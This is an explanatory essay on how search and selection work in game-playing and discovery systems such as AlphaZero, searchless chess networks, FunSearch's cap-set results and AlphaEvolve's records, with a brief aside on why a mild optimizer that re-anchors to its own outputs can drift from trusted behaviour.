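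The two kinds of search also handle evaluation errors differently. Stockfish and Elmo assume best play by both sides and pass the value of a single final position back to the current one. If the evaluator badly overrates one position, that error can decide the move. AlphaZero averages the evaluations of all positions it has looked at below a move, so errors tend to cancel out. The AlphaZero paper suggests this is why a tree search could make good use of a neural network's estimates, which are powerful but sometimes wrong in odd ways. Averaging partly remedies the general problem that heavy selection favors whatever the evaluator overrates.

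*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, calls it interesting that AlphaZero did slightly better than AlphaGo Zero without exploiting the board's symmetries. But the Go result is weak evidence of which method is better in the long run, because DeepMind trained its strongest AlphaGo Zero for far longer than the version AlphaZero played.

### Chess without search

The 2016 AlphaGo tests did not include a version that scores every legal move once with the value network and plays the best. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested something very close to this for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They ran a tournament that included three forms each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method.

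| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The value-only versions presumably evaluate the position after each legal move and choose the move that leaves the opponent worst off, as the researchers' own models of this type do. For AlphaZero, this step added 215 points over playing the policy's first choice, and a modest tree search added another 478. The difference was larger on chess puzzles, which required the program to find the entire winning sequence. AlphaZero's policy solved 56% of them, its value network 82%, and the full search 96%. So in many positions where the policy's first choice was wrong, the value network could identify the right move without deep search. This makes it more plausible that AlphaGo's value network could have picked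 out move 37 by itself, though that was a different network for a different game.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network to play without search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish score every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. The largest network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. A network can thus learn much of what a search finds, but in the tournament this one rated 2,299, about 400 points below the Stockfish version that had scored its training moves, which rated 2,711.

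Later work has used both approaches. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trains another searchless network on the output of a newer version of Stockfish. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a Leela network that learned from self-play with search, and describes its policy, without search, as playing at grandmaster level. The paper's match is limited evidence for this, because BT4's five wins were all against one player rated a little over 2,100, well below grandmaster level.

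The strongest chess engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings from April 2026 of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. Stockfish now uses a neural network to evaluate positions, but it has kept its older style of search. AlphaZero's victory in 2017 therefore didn't settle whether a selective search with a large network is better than a very fast search with a small one.

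### Exchanging training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a given amount of training can replace. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board, with boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He then varied the size of their search during play from 1 to 512 positions.

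On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, down to a search of one position, which is the network alone. At that rate, a network would need about 35 times as much training to do without a 64-position search. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training. He attributes the result to search having to optimize only the current position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions that might arise.

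Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. The win rate is the same in a toy game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, which is best-of-n against best-of-2n. Jones calls the agreement serendipity on the evidence he has, but it suggests that, in Hex at least, more compute might act like more draws from a pool of strategies.

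*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similarly steady returns to training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. But these games and Hex are all small. A program can play perfectly on the Hex boards Jones used, so a network can come close to perfect play on its own, leaving little for search to add. The 2,130-point gap in Go is a reason not to assume that training can replace search entirely in harder games.

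### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, could learn to see moves that humans find improbable but that AlphaZero's training had made probable. The researchers looked for directions in the network's internal activity that were associated with a particular plan in AlphaZero's search. They kept those that a second AI program could learn from and that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. They then used each of these "concepts" to produce a set of chess positions.

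The grandmasters first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

This is about 13 of 52 puzzles correct before and 24 of 52 after. The fourth player's gain was one puzzle. There was no comparison group, the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and "correct" meant agreeing with AlphaZero. I would treat the result as encouraging but far from conclusive.

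The players' comments are more informative about where a low prior comes from. In one position AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn in front of its own king, which one grandmaster called "not natural". After the training phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, so by then they were thinking of the move but not trusting it. Schut and colleagues speculate that human principles, such as getting the king to safety early, make people discount ideas that AlphaZero weighs without that bias.

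We can't tell from the study whether AlphaZero's policy network alone rated these moves highly, because the method used the network and the search together.

### Search as optimization with a penalty

AlphaZero's search follows its priors but can overrule them. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out how strongly the priors hold it back. They showed that the share of visits each move receives approximates the policy y that maximizes

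Σ y(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(prior, y)

The first part is the average value of the moves the policy chooses. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior, where

KL(prior, y) = Σ prior(a) · log(prior(a) / y(a))

The weight λ equals c · √N / (A + N), where c is the exploration constant, N is the number of visits so far and A is the number of legal moves. It shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a longer search depends less on the prior.

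The connection with the search is fairly direct. At the maximum, Q(a) + λ · prior(a) / y(a) must be the same for every move, because otherwise shifting some probability from one move to another would improve the total. AlphaZero's selection rule computes almost exactly this sum, with the move's current share of visits in place of y(a), and visits the move for which it is highest. The visit raises that move's share and so lowers its score. Repeating this pushes the scores towards equality. If α is their common value, the solution is

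y(a) = λ · prior(a) / (α − Q(a))

with α set so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are two moves, a familiar one with a prior of 0.9999 and a value of 0.50, and a rare one with a prior of 0.0001 and a value of 0.55. With λ = 0.01, α is just above 0.55, so the familiar move gets 0.01 × 0.9999 / 0.05, or about 20%, and the rare move gets the other 80%.

Reinforcement learning on language models usually penalizes the opposite direction, KL(y, prior), which is also the one used to measure how far best-of-n moves from its base. The solution is then

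y(a) ∝ prior(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

The rare move's advantage of 0.05 multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability from 1 in 10,000 to only 1.5%.

The two penalties weight the changes by different probabilities. KL(prior, y) weights each move by its prior. The rare move's weight is only 0.0001, so raising its probability to 80% has almost no direct effect on the penalty. Almost all of the penalty comes from taking probability away from the familiar move. The total is 1.6 nats, which at λ = 0.01 is a penalty of 0.016, less than the 0.04 gained in value. KL(y, prior) weights each move by its *new* probability, so the rare move's improbability under the prior gets a weight of 0.8. The total is 6.9 nats, and the resulting penalty of 0.069 exceeds the gain.

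| Penalty weight λ | Rare move's share with KL(prior, y) | Rare move's share with KL(y, prior) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 0.02 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 80% | 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 90% | 69% |
| 0.001 | 98% | over 99.9% |

In the first direction, the rare move gets most of the probability soon after λ falls below 0.05, the move's advantage in value. Its prior hardly matters, since a move with a prior of one in a billion would also reach about 80% when λ is 0.01. In the other direction, the prior still matters, and the rare move reaches 50% only when λ falls to about 0.0054, which is 0.05 divided by the logarithm of the prior odds against the move.

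The formula takes the value of every move as known, but a real search has no value for a move it hasn't tried. The prior therefore strongly affects whether the search discovers a rare move's merit, though it has little effect after that. With c = 5, λ reaches 0.01 after about 250,000 visits, and the formula then gives the rare move 80%. But if untried moves start with a value of 0, as in AlphaGo Zero, the search wouldn't try this move until about a million visits, when its bonus reaches the familiar move's 0.50.

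Grill and colleagues note a version of this problem, in which training improves the priors only of moves that the search has sampled at least once. They tested a variant that used the exact solution in place of visit counts, both to choose moves and to train the network. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with 5 simulations per search, the variant clearly beat MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. With 50 simulations, the two performed similarly, which fits the theory's prediction that visit counts approach the exact solution as the search gets longer.

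### An anchor that moves

The penalty measures distance from the prior at the start of the current search. Training then changes the prior, so the next search is tied to a different policy. The effect is easy to underestimate, even with the direction that held the rare move to 1.5%. Here is the same example with λ = 0.01 and KL(y, prior), when each round's policy becomes the prior for the next:

| Round | Rare move's probability | Distance from previous policy, in nats | Distance from original policy, in nats |
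| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.01% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 69% | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.4 | 9.2 |

Each round multiplies the rare move's odds by 148. No round moves the policy more than 2.3 nats from the previous one, but the last policy is 9.2 nats from the first. If the values stay the same, n rounds with penalty weight λ produce exactly the same policy as one round with weight λ/n.

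A quantilizer would drift in the same way if its output became its next base distribution. With q = 0.5, it samples from the top half of its base distribution, so one round can at most double any action's probability. Two rounds select the top quarter, and 14 rounds are equivalent to a single round with q = 1/16,384. That is enough to make a 1-in-10,000 action certain, if it is the best one available. For comparison, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run generated nearly 200 batches of 25,000 games.

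For DeepMind, this drift was the purpose of training. The first policy was random, so nobody had a reason to stay near it, and the rules of Go gave the correct result of every finished game, however strange the play became. A mild optimizer, by contrast, starts from a distribution that people trust, and its evaluator may be wrong. If it re-anchors to its own latest behaviour, it can still drift far from the behaviour they trusted, even with a strict limit on each round, so the limit has to apply to the distance from the original base distribution.

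## FunSearch and the cap set problem

AlphaGo Zero's training changed its network's weights after each round of self-play. FunSearch, which DeepMind announced in December 2023, changes its language model's prompt and leaves the weights fixed. The model writes short programs, an evaluator scores them, and the best ones go into later prompts as examples to build on. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used this method to improve two records in a well-known area of combinatorics, as reported in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

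### Cap sets

A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. Each coordinate of a point is 0, 1 or 2, and arithmetic wraps around, so 2 + 1 = 0. Three different points lie on a line if they add up to 0 in every coordinate.

The two-dimensional grid has nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would complete a line, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3), which wraps around to (0,0). Each of the other four points also completes a line, and no two-dimensional cap set has more than four points.

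Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. In dimension 8, which has 6,561 points, the largest known cap set before FunSearch had 496 points and came from a complicated combination of lower-dimensional ones. FunSearch found one with 512, though a larger one may exist.

Mathematicians care more about how fast the maximum grows with the dimension. If the largest cap set in n dimensions has c points, the nth root of c approaches a constant as n increases. Any particular cap set gives a lower bound on this constant, but the 512-point cap set in eight dimensions gives only 2.181, and Tyrrell had already proved a bound of 2.2180. FunSearch raised the bound to 2.2202 with a different method. The best upper bound is still much higher, at 2.756. Dion Gijswijt and Jordan Ellenberg proved it, and Ellenberg also worked on FunSearch.

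The 2.2202 bound relies on admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. Every vector in an admissible set has the same number of nonzero entries, no two vectors have them in exactly the same positions, and any three vectors must differ in a prescribed way in at least one coordinate. The set I(15,10), for example, consists of vectors of length 15 with 10 nonzero entries, one for each of the 3,003 ways to choose the 10 positions. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) notes that FunSearch had to find only one finite object of this kind. A construction similar to one that Edel published in 2004 then turned it into a bound for arbitrarily high dimensions.

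### The program-search loop

In FunSearch, the language model writes part of a program that builds a cap set, rather than the set itself. A person first writes a program skeleton that sorts all 6,561 points by priority, goes through them in order, and adds every point that doesn't complete a line with two points already chosen. The model may rewrite only the priority function, which gives each point a number. The resulting set is always a valid cap set, so the evaluator only counts its points and can't overrate a bad result as AlphaGo's value network could.

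At the start, the priority function returns 0 for every point, and the skeleton breaks ties by taking points in numerical order. In two dimensions, it takes (0,0) and (0,1), skips (0,2), takes (1,0) and (1,1), and rejects the rest, which gives the four-point example above. In eight dimensions, the same procedure gives the 256 points with no coordinate equal to 2, so the skeleton reaches half the record size before the model has written anything.

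Each round of the loop then works like this:

1. A database holds 10 separate populations of programs, called islands. It picks an island at random and takes two priority functions from it, favoring high scores and, among functions with the same scores, short ones.
2. It puts both functions into a prompt as versions 0 and 1, with the worse one first, and adds the empty header of a version 2.
3. The language model fills in version 2. It produces four completions for each prompt.
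4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with each new function and records the size of the resulting set. It discards functions that take more than 30 seconds or give invalid output.
5. The database stores each working function on the island that supplied the prompt.
6. Every four hours, the database clears the five islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each of them with the top program from a surviving island.

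The islands keep one early success from taking over every prompt. DeepMind used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code, and did not train it further on these problems. The team chose a fast model over a better but slower one because the method needs on the order of a million samples. According to *QUBE* (2024), a later variant of the method, most earlier systems that combined language models with evolution generated fewer than 10,000 samples.

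### How the prompt changes the odds

The base policy here is Codey's distribution over completions, which depends on the prompt. The first prompt contains only the trivial starting function. Later prompts contain functions that already build large sets, and the completions resemble them. Like AlphaZero's prior, this distribution changes as the search goes on, although Codey's weights stay fixed.

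Inverting the number of samples can greatly overstate the probability that the model would have written the winning program from the first prompt. Suppose the winning function needs three changes, and each one appears in 1 in 100,000 completions of a prompt that contains the previous ones. If every change also raises the score, evolution finds all three in about 300,000 samples. But if the changes are independent, a single completion of the first prompt contains all three only once in 10¹⁵ samples. The base-2 logarithm of the sample count is about 18 bits, but the selection relative to the first prompt is about 50 bits.

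Step-by-step checking gives this same saving in a long proof. The saving depends on the score reflecting partial progress, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues list rich scoring feedback among the conditions under which FunSearch works best. The example may overstate the saving, because the model might be able to write an equally good function in one go, without those three changes.

### What each part contributed

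Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512 points. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had more success with admissible sets, where all 15 reported runs improved on the earlier growth bound. They used one admissible-set problem, the search for a full I(15,10), to test the system with parts removed. Their supplement gives results for five runs of each version, with up to about 2.5 million programs per run.

| Version | What changed | Runs that found the full set |
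| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | – | 2 of 5 |
| No merging | One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| Less diversity | One island instead of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | Every sample comes from the initial prompt | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | The model writes code that lists all candidate vectors in order | 0 of 5 |

These counts are too small to prove much. If the full system and a version with no successes were equally good, the full system would still get both successes 22% of the time. The average size of the sets is better evidence, and removing the skeleton or the evolution reduced it the most. The single-island version found large sets but never a full-size one. Removing merging reduced the average size the least, though that version also did worse than the full system on cap sets in dimension 8.

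The "no skeleton" result understates how much people contributed. Even in that version, a human-written procedure went through the model's list and rejected invalid vectors, and the researchers still restricted the search to sets with a particular symmetry.

The team also replaced Codey with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters. StarCoder never found the full set, though its best sets still improved on the old growth bound. In another test, the researchers edited the programs with random mutations instead of a language model. They designed the mutations by hand and tuned them to be able to reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. None of these runs got within 240 vectors of the full set, even after more than 50 million programs.

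Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, gives figures from DeepMind for the best Codey run:

| Calls to the model | Vectors in the best set | Vectors missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,842 | 1,161 |
| 840 | 2,535 | 468 |
| 88,548 | 2,928 | 75 |
| 1,732,100 | 3,003 | 0 |

With Codey, the search came within 75 vectors in fewer than 90,000 calls, so the learned policy made a large difference. But random mutation still did better than the researchers had expected, which they take as a sign that the skeleton and the evolution contribute a lot on their own. The first 840 calls closed 60% of the gap, and 95% of all calls came after the set was 97.5% complete.

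Other kinds of search did worse than FunSearch on large problems. A conventional constraint solver, running 1,024 instances in parallel for at least 50 hours each, could not find a full I(12,7). FunSearch found one without added symmetry. Alhussein Fawzi of DeepMind told Davis that the team had first tried to build the sets directly with reinforcement learning, but that this did not scale to large problems.

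### A rough estimate of the bits of selection

If the ablation's five runs without evolution each generated the full 2.5 million programs, they drew 12.5 million samples from the initial prompt without success. With a success chance of 1 in 4.2 million or higher per sample, they would have had at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. So the I(15,10) result probably required at least 22 bits of selection relative to the initial prompt.

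As a central guess, each stage in Davis's figures can be treated as a single improvement whose probability is one over the number of calls it took. The stages took 840, about 88,000 and about 1.6 million calls, which correspond to 9.7, 16.4 and 20.6 bits of improbability. If the stages are independent, the total is about 47 bits.

That estimate is very rough. Each stage probably consisted of several smaller improvements, which would raise the total, and the figures come from the best of five runs, which makes the steps look easier than they usually are. But the model may have had other ways to write an equally good function, which would lower the total. The evidence is consistent with a true value of 30 bits or of 100.

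The 512-point cap set is harder to assess because the team published no test that sampled only from its first prompt. If each of the 140 runs generated 2 million programs, there was one success per 70 million programs, or 26 bits of selection. That figure is for sampling with evolution. The selection relative to the first prompt is probably larger, by an unknown amount.

All these figures assume the skeleton is given. Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025) calculate in *X-evolve* that there are about 10⁷⁷⁹ ways to choose 512 of the 6,561 points, so specifying one exact set takes about 2,600 bits. This is only an upper limit, because other cap sets of the same size would also count as successes. Still, people probably closed most of the gap between a random choice of points and a record cap set when they decided to search for short functions inside a procedure that always produces valid sets.

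### How much credit belongs to people

People contributed more to the growth bound than to the 512-point cap set. FunSearch first found a full I(12,7), which raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the priority function and noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They ran FunSearch again with a score that favored more interpretable functions. They also confirmed that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged.

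The researchers then rewrote the skeleton to build only sets with this symmetry, which made the search space much smaller. With this restriction, FunSearch found a full I(15,10), which gave a bound of 2.2194, and then a set of 237,984 vectors, which raised the bound to 2.2202. Of the 0.0022 total gain, 0.0018 came after the researchers had narrowed the search. FunSearch did not find a full I(15,10) without the restriction.

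However, the researchers had learned of the symmetry from the program. Three of five runs found a full I(12,7), and all three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of full sets are. The chance that three full sets picked at random would all be symmetric is less than one in a million. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute this tendency towards symmetry to FunSearch's bias towards short programs and to the model's training on human code. The experiments do not separate these two causes.

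Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, considers this exchange the most interesting part of the project and gives Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for it. In DeepMind's announcement, *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), Ellenberg describes the programs as more than a source of raw data: "When I study them, I learn something". The two views are compatible because FunSearch produced code containing the regularity before anyone had thought of it, but had no component that could recognize the regularity and redesign the search around it.

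The priority function that produced the 512-point set depends on whether certain coordinates match those at the same positions counted from the other end of the vector. The researchers used this symmetry to work out an explicit description of the set as four groups of 128 points, which resembles a known construction of the largest cap set in dimension 6.

Davis's main criticism is that FunSearch's success is no evidence that the language model understands mathematics. The model receives no description of the problem or of how the skeleton will use its output. It gets two functions and writes a third in the same style, about a million times. Davis argues that a model with superhuman mathematical ability would have no chance to use that ability here.

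Davis slightly overstates how little the model is given. The one-line description of the priority function in the published skeleton mentions the cap set, and prompts for this method normally include that description. But the prompts leave out the sorting procedure and the scoring rule. Romera-Paredes and colleagues largely agree with Davis on the facts, writing that the model probably uses little context about the problem and should be seen as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

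The test with random mutations shows that what Codey had learned about how people write code made useful changes far more common, even if it had learned nothing useful about cap sets. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025), a philosophical study, likewise attributes the achievement to how the components were arranged, since the model had no special training in mathematics.

The choice of problem matters too. Davis notes that the paper does not say whether the team tried FunSearch on other problems and failed, so its success rate across problems is unknown. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) says that AI's headline successes across science rely on careful problem formulation and strong checks. The cap set problem had an exact score and rewarded partial progress, and the team included a world expert on it.

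### Later attempts

Ellenberg later helped write a cheaper version of FunSearch for working mathematicians. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, tested it on the same eight-dimensional problem with seven newer language models and eight runs for each. The largest cap set they found had 448 points. Two of the cheapest models found sets of that size for less than a dollar per run, while the largest set GPT-4o found, at $20 per run, had 397.

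Each run's budget of about 2 million tokens would cover perhaps several thousand programs, too few for a fair attempt to repeat the original result. But a larger budget did not clearly help. One run of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 times as many tokens reached 370, while the best of its eight short runs had reached 379. Ellenberg and colleagues suggest that the model's own earlier programs in the prompt may influence it too strongly. If so, evolution can also trap the search by moving the distribution towards a mediocre solution. The researchers also warn that the newer models' training data may include the record-breaking program, though none of these models reproduced its result.

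X-evolve, a method by Zhai and colleagues, found a 512-point cap set in 3 of 5 runs and needs up to 100 times fewer calls to the language model. The model marks parts of its program as adjustable, and a separate algorithm tests different settings. One program can represent about 10¹⁵ variants, so part of the reduction comes from moving the search from the language model to that algorithm.

X-evolve's prompt also included the hint that the score depends on how a coordinate relates to its neighbors and to its mirror image, which FunSearch was not given. The DeepMind team had found the mirror relationship by reading the 512-point program. Zhai and colleagues report that such hints greatly help the search, so the higher success rate reflects a better starting distribution as well as a better method. For the growth bound, they also restricted the search to the symmetric sets discovered through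 FunSearch.

Mathematicians have since used FunSearch on other problems. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) describes a search for pairs of permutations, mostly with a small Mistral model that the researchers chose because it was cheap. It cautions that programs evolved for one case of a problem tend not to work well on other cases. The cap set results partly fit this, since DeepMind published a different priority function for dimension 9.

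FunSearch no longer holds the record for the growth bound:

| Lower bound | Source |
| --- | --- |
| 2.2173 | Edel, 2004 |
| 2.2180 | Tyrrell, 2022 |
| 2.2202 | FunSearch, 2023 |
| 2.2203 | X-evolve, 2025 |
| 2.2208, later 2.22175 | Naslund, from 2024 or earlier |
| 2.2292 | *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) |

Zhai and colleagues present 2.2203 as a new record, but *Past and future of the cap set problem* (2024) had listed Naslund's 2.2208 a year earlier. The 2026 paper claims a gain over Naslund's 2.22175 that is more than three times FunSearch's gain over Tyrrell. Its argument derives a better lower bound from any proven one. Repeating this step nine times accounts for the last part of the increase, from 2.2289 to 2.2292.

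## AlphaEvolve and the tests against plain sampling

FunSearch could rewrite one short function inside a human-written skeleton. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps the evolutionary loop but has stronger language models edit whole programs. It set records on more than a dozen mathematical problems. To test how much of this success depended on the evolutionary search, other researchers then asked a language model for many separate programs and kept the best one.

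### From single functions to whole programs

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, list the main differences between the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | The strongest available, which do help |
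| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs with their scores and output, instructions, papers |
| Time to evaluate a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |

A user supplies an evaluator and a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. Gemini 2.0 Flash then proposes edits at a high rate, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes better ones. To save time, the evaluator can run easy tests first and harder ones only on programs that do well.

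Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, calls the drop from FunSearch's millions of samples to AlphaEvolve's thousands remarkable and unexpected, and would like to know how DeepMind achieved it. It is probably partly because AlphaEvolve can use far more computation on each sample. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per program feasible, 300 times FunSearch's limit.

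Much of that computation is itself search. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used what they call search mode for most problems. The language model writes programs that search for a good construction, such as a dense packing of circles. Each program starts from the best construction found so far and runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds. Its score is the quality of the best construction it finds. Early programs tend to make large changes to poor constructions, and later ones fine-tune good ones, so a record may come from a chain of quite different programs.

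One call to the language model can therefore test millions of constructions. If 2,000 programs test a million constructions each, the system examines 2 billion constructions (31 bits), so counting only the model's 2,000 samples (11 bits) leaves out most of AlphaEvolve's search.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Splitting each 4×4 matrix into four 2×2 blocks and applying his method first to the blocks, then within them, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

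According to Novikov and colleagues, nobody had got below 49 multiplications in 56 years with a method of this type that works for ordinary numbers. A method with 47 existed, but only for arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1. Other methods with fewer than 49 can't be applied repeatedly to the blocks of larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's method can, so its small saving accumulates with each level of blocks. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 complex matrices takes five levels and about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

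Davis doubts that the result has much practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so for matrices of real numbers AlphaEvolve's method would need between 50 and 144. His objection doesn't rule out a different method that uses 48 real multiplications.

The language models found the 48 multiplications indirectly, by editing a program that searched for them. AlphaEvolve started with a standard optimizer, which adjusts the numbers in a candidate method until the method multiplies matrices correctly. Over 15 successive edits, AlphaEvolve changed the optimizer's starting values, error measure and settings, and added random noise to help it explore. It also added a penalty for numbers that were far from whole or half numbers. The researchers had asked in the prompt for nearly whole numbers, so the idea for the penalty came partly from them. The evaluator ran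 each optimizer from many random starting points and rounded the results to make them exact. It then scored the optimizer by the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number.

Most of these edits use familiar machine-learning techniques, so individually they may not have been very improbable. As with FunSearch, evolution could collect them one at a time. If each of the 15 edits appeared in 1 of 100 samples, collecting them all this way would take about 1,500 samples. Only one in 10³⁰ samples would contain all 15 at once, an improbability of about 100 bits.

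### The kissing number and other records

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 spheres to 593. Davis notes that the proven upper limit is 868, so this closed 0.36% of the gap between the old record and the limit. He suspects that the mathematical methods behind the 592 record will prove more fruitful.

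Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the system matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 problems and beat it on 20%. These rates may overstate the system's ability if other methods could easily beat the same results, or understate it, since many of the matched results may already be optimal. Davis complained that DeepMind had described only the 13 problems with improvements and had not published how much human time, computing and trial and error they took.

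Some of the records did not last long. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) compares results on three of the problems. Two involve finding the smallest regular hexagon that can hold 11 or 12 smaller ones. The other, the second autocorrelation inequality, involves finding a function that comes as close as possible to a theoretical limit of 1.

| Problem | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Later |
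| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 hexagons (lower is better) | 3.9434 | 3.9301 | 3.9249, then 3.9245 |
| 12 hexagons (lower is better) | 4.0000 | 3.9419 | 3.9417, then 3.9416 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8892 | 0.8962, then 0.9610 | 0.9626 |

Conventional optimization software produced the first of the later hexagon results, without a language model. The second came from a program that Kravatskiy and colleagues' system evolved without human edits. On the autocorrelation inequality, that system reached 0.9512 by itself, and 0.9626 only after a person edited the evolved program so it could start from AlphaEvolve's solution. AlphaEvolve's hexagon packings were thus new but within reach of ordinary numerical methods. Georgiev and colleagues concede that this is likely true of some of their own improvements.

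Google also uses AlphaEvolve for engineering. Novikov and colleagues report that a scheduling rule it found recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity of Google's data centers. In Google DeepMind's follow-up post, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean describes an AlphaEvolve circuit design as counterintuitive yet efficient enough to go into Google's next AI chips. The post doesn't describe the circuit or how likely the model was to propose it, so the design can't be compared with move 37.

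### DeepMind's tests with parts removed

Novikov and colleagues removed components from AlphaEvolve on two tasks, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, with three runs of each version. One version had no evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time, which is plain sampling from a fixed prompt. It did worse than the full system on both tasks.

Removing the background information from the prompt also worsened results on both problems. On matrix multiplication, results also got worse when AlphaEvolve used only a small model, could change just one function, or stopped evolving the instructions in the prompt. The published curves average over many matrix sizes or dimensions, so we can't tell whether plain sampling would eventually have reached 48 multiplications or 593 spheres.

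### The study of 67 problems

Georgiev and Gómez-Serrano worked with the mathematicians Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner to apply AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, and they reported the failures as well as the successes. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known result on most of the problems, improved on it for several, and fell short of it on others. It did best when small improvements to a construction produced small improvements in the score, and sometimes struggled otherwise.

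The choice of score could affect how well the search worked. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting the touching pairs gives no credit for cylinders that almost touch, so the team used a score based on the distances between them, which led to faster and better results.

Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that combine standard ideas but that nobody had found because the search would have taken too long. They do not recommend it for problems that need deep new insights.

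#### Stronger and weaker models

The team compared two language models, one of which cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token as the other. They tested both on the first autocorrelation inequality, which asks how low the peak of a function's convolution with itself can be (roughly, the result of multiplying the function by shifted mirror images of itself and adding up). The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls. If calls behaved like independent draws, the better model would have been about twice as likely to succeed on each call, a difference of about one bit.

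The cheapest way to beat the earlier record was to run the cheap model many times, which took a few dollars in model fees. The stronger model's advantage tended to grow on harder problems, and the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions in a problem about Nikodym sets. Runs that mixed both models sometimes beat runs with only expensive ones, perhaps because the cheap model's suggestions added variety.

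#### A hint that contained only a number

A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid where lines wrap around at the edges. Every point of the grid must lie on some line whose other points are all in the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. In two dimensions the grid has q² points, and for certain values of q mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^1.5 of them.

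Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only on the order of q log q points. The team then repeated the experiment, telling AlphaEvolve that the better size was possible but not how to achieve it. It immediately found sets that left out a small constant times q^1.5 points, and eventually several that matched the known result. For q = 10,201, ignoring constants, q log q is about 94,000 and q^1.5 is about a million.

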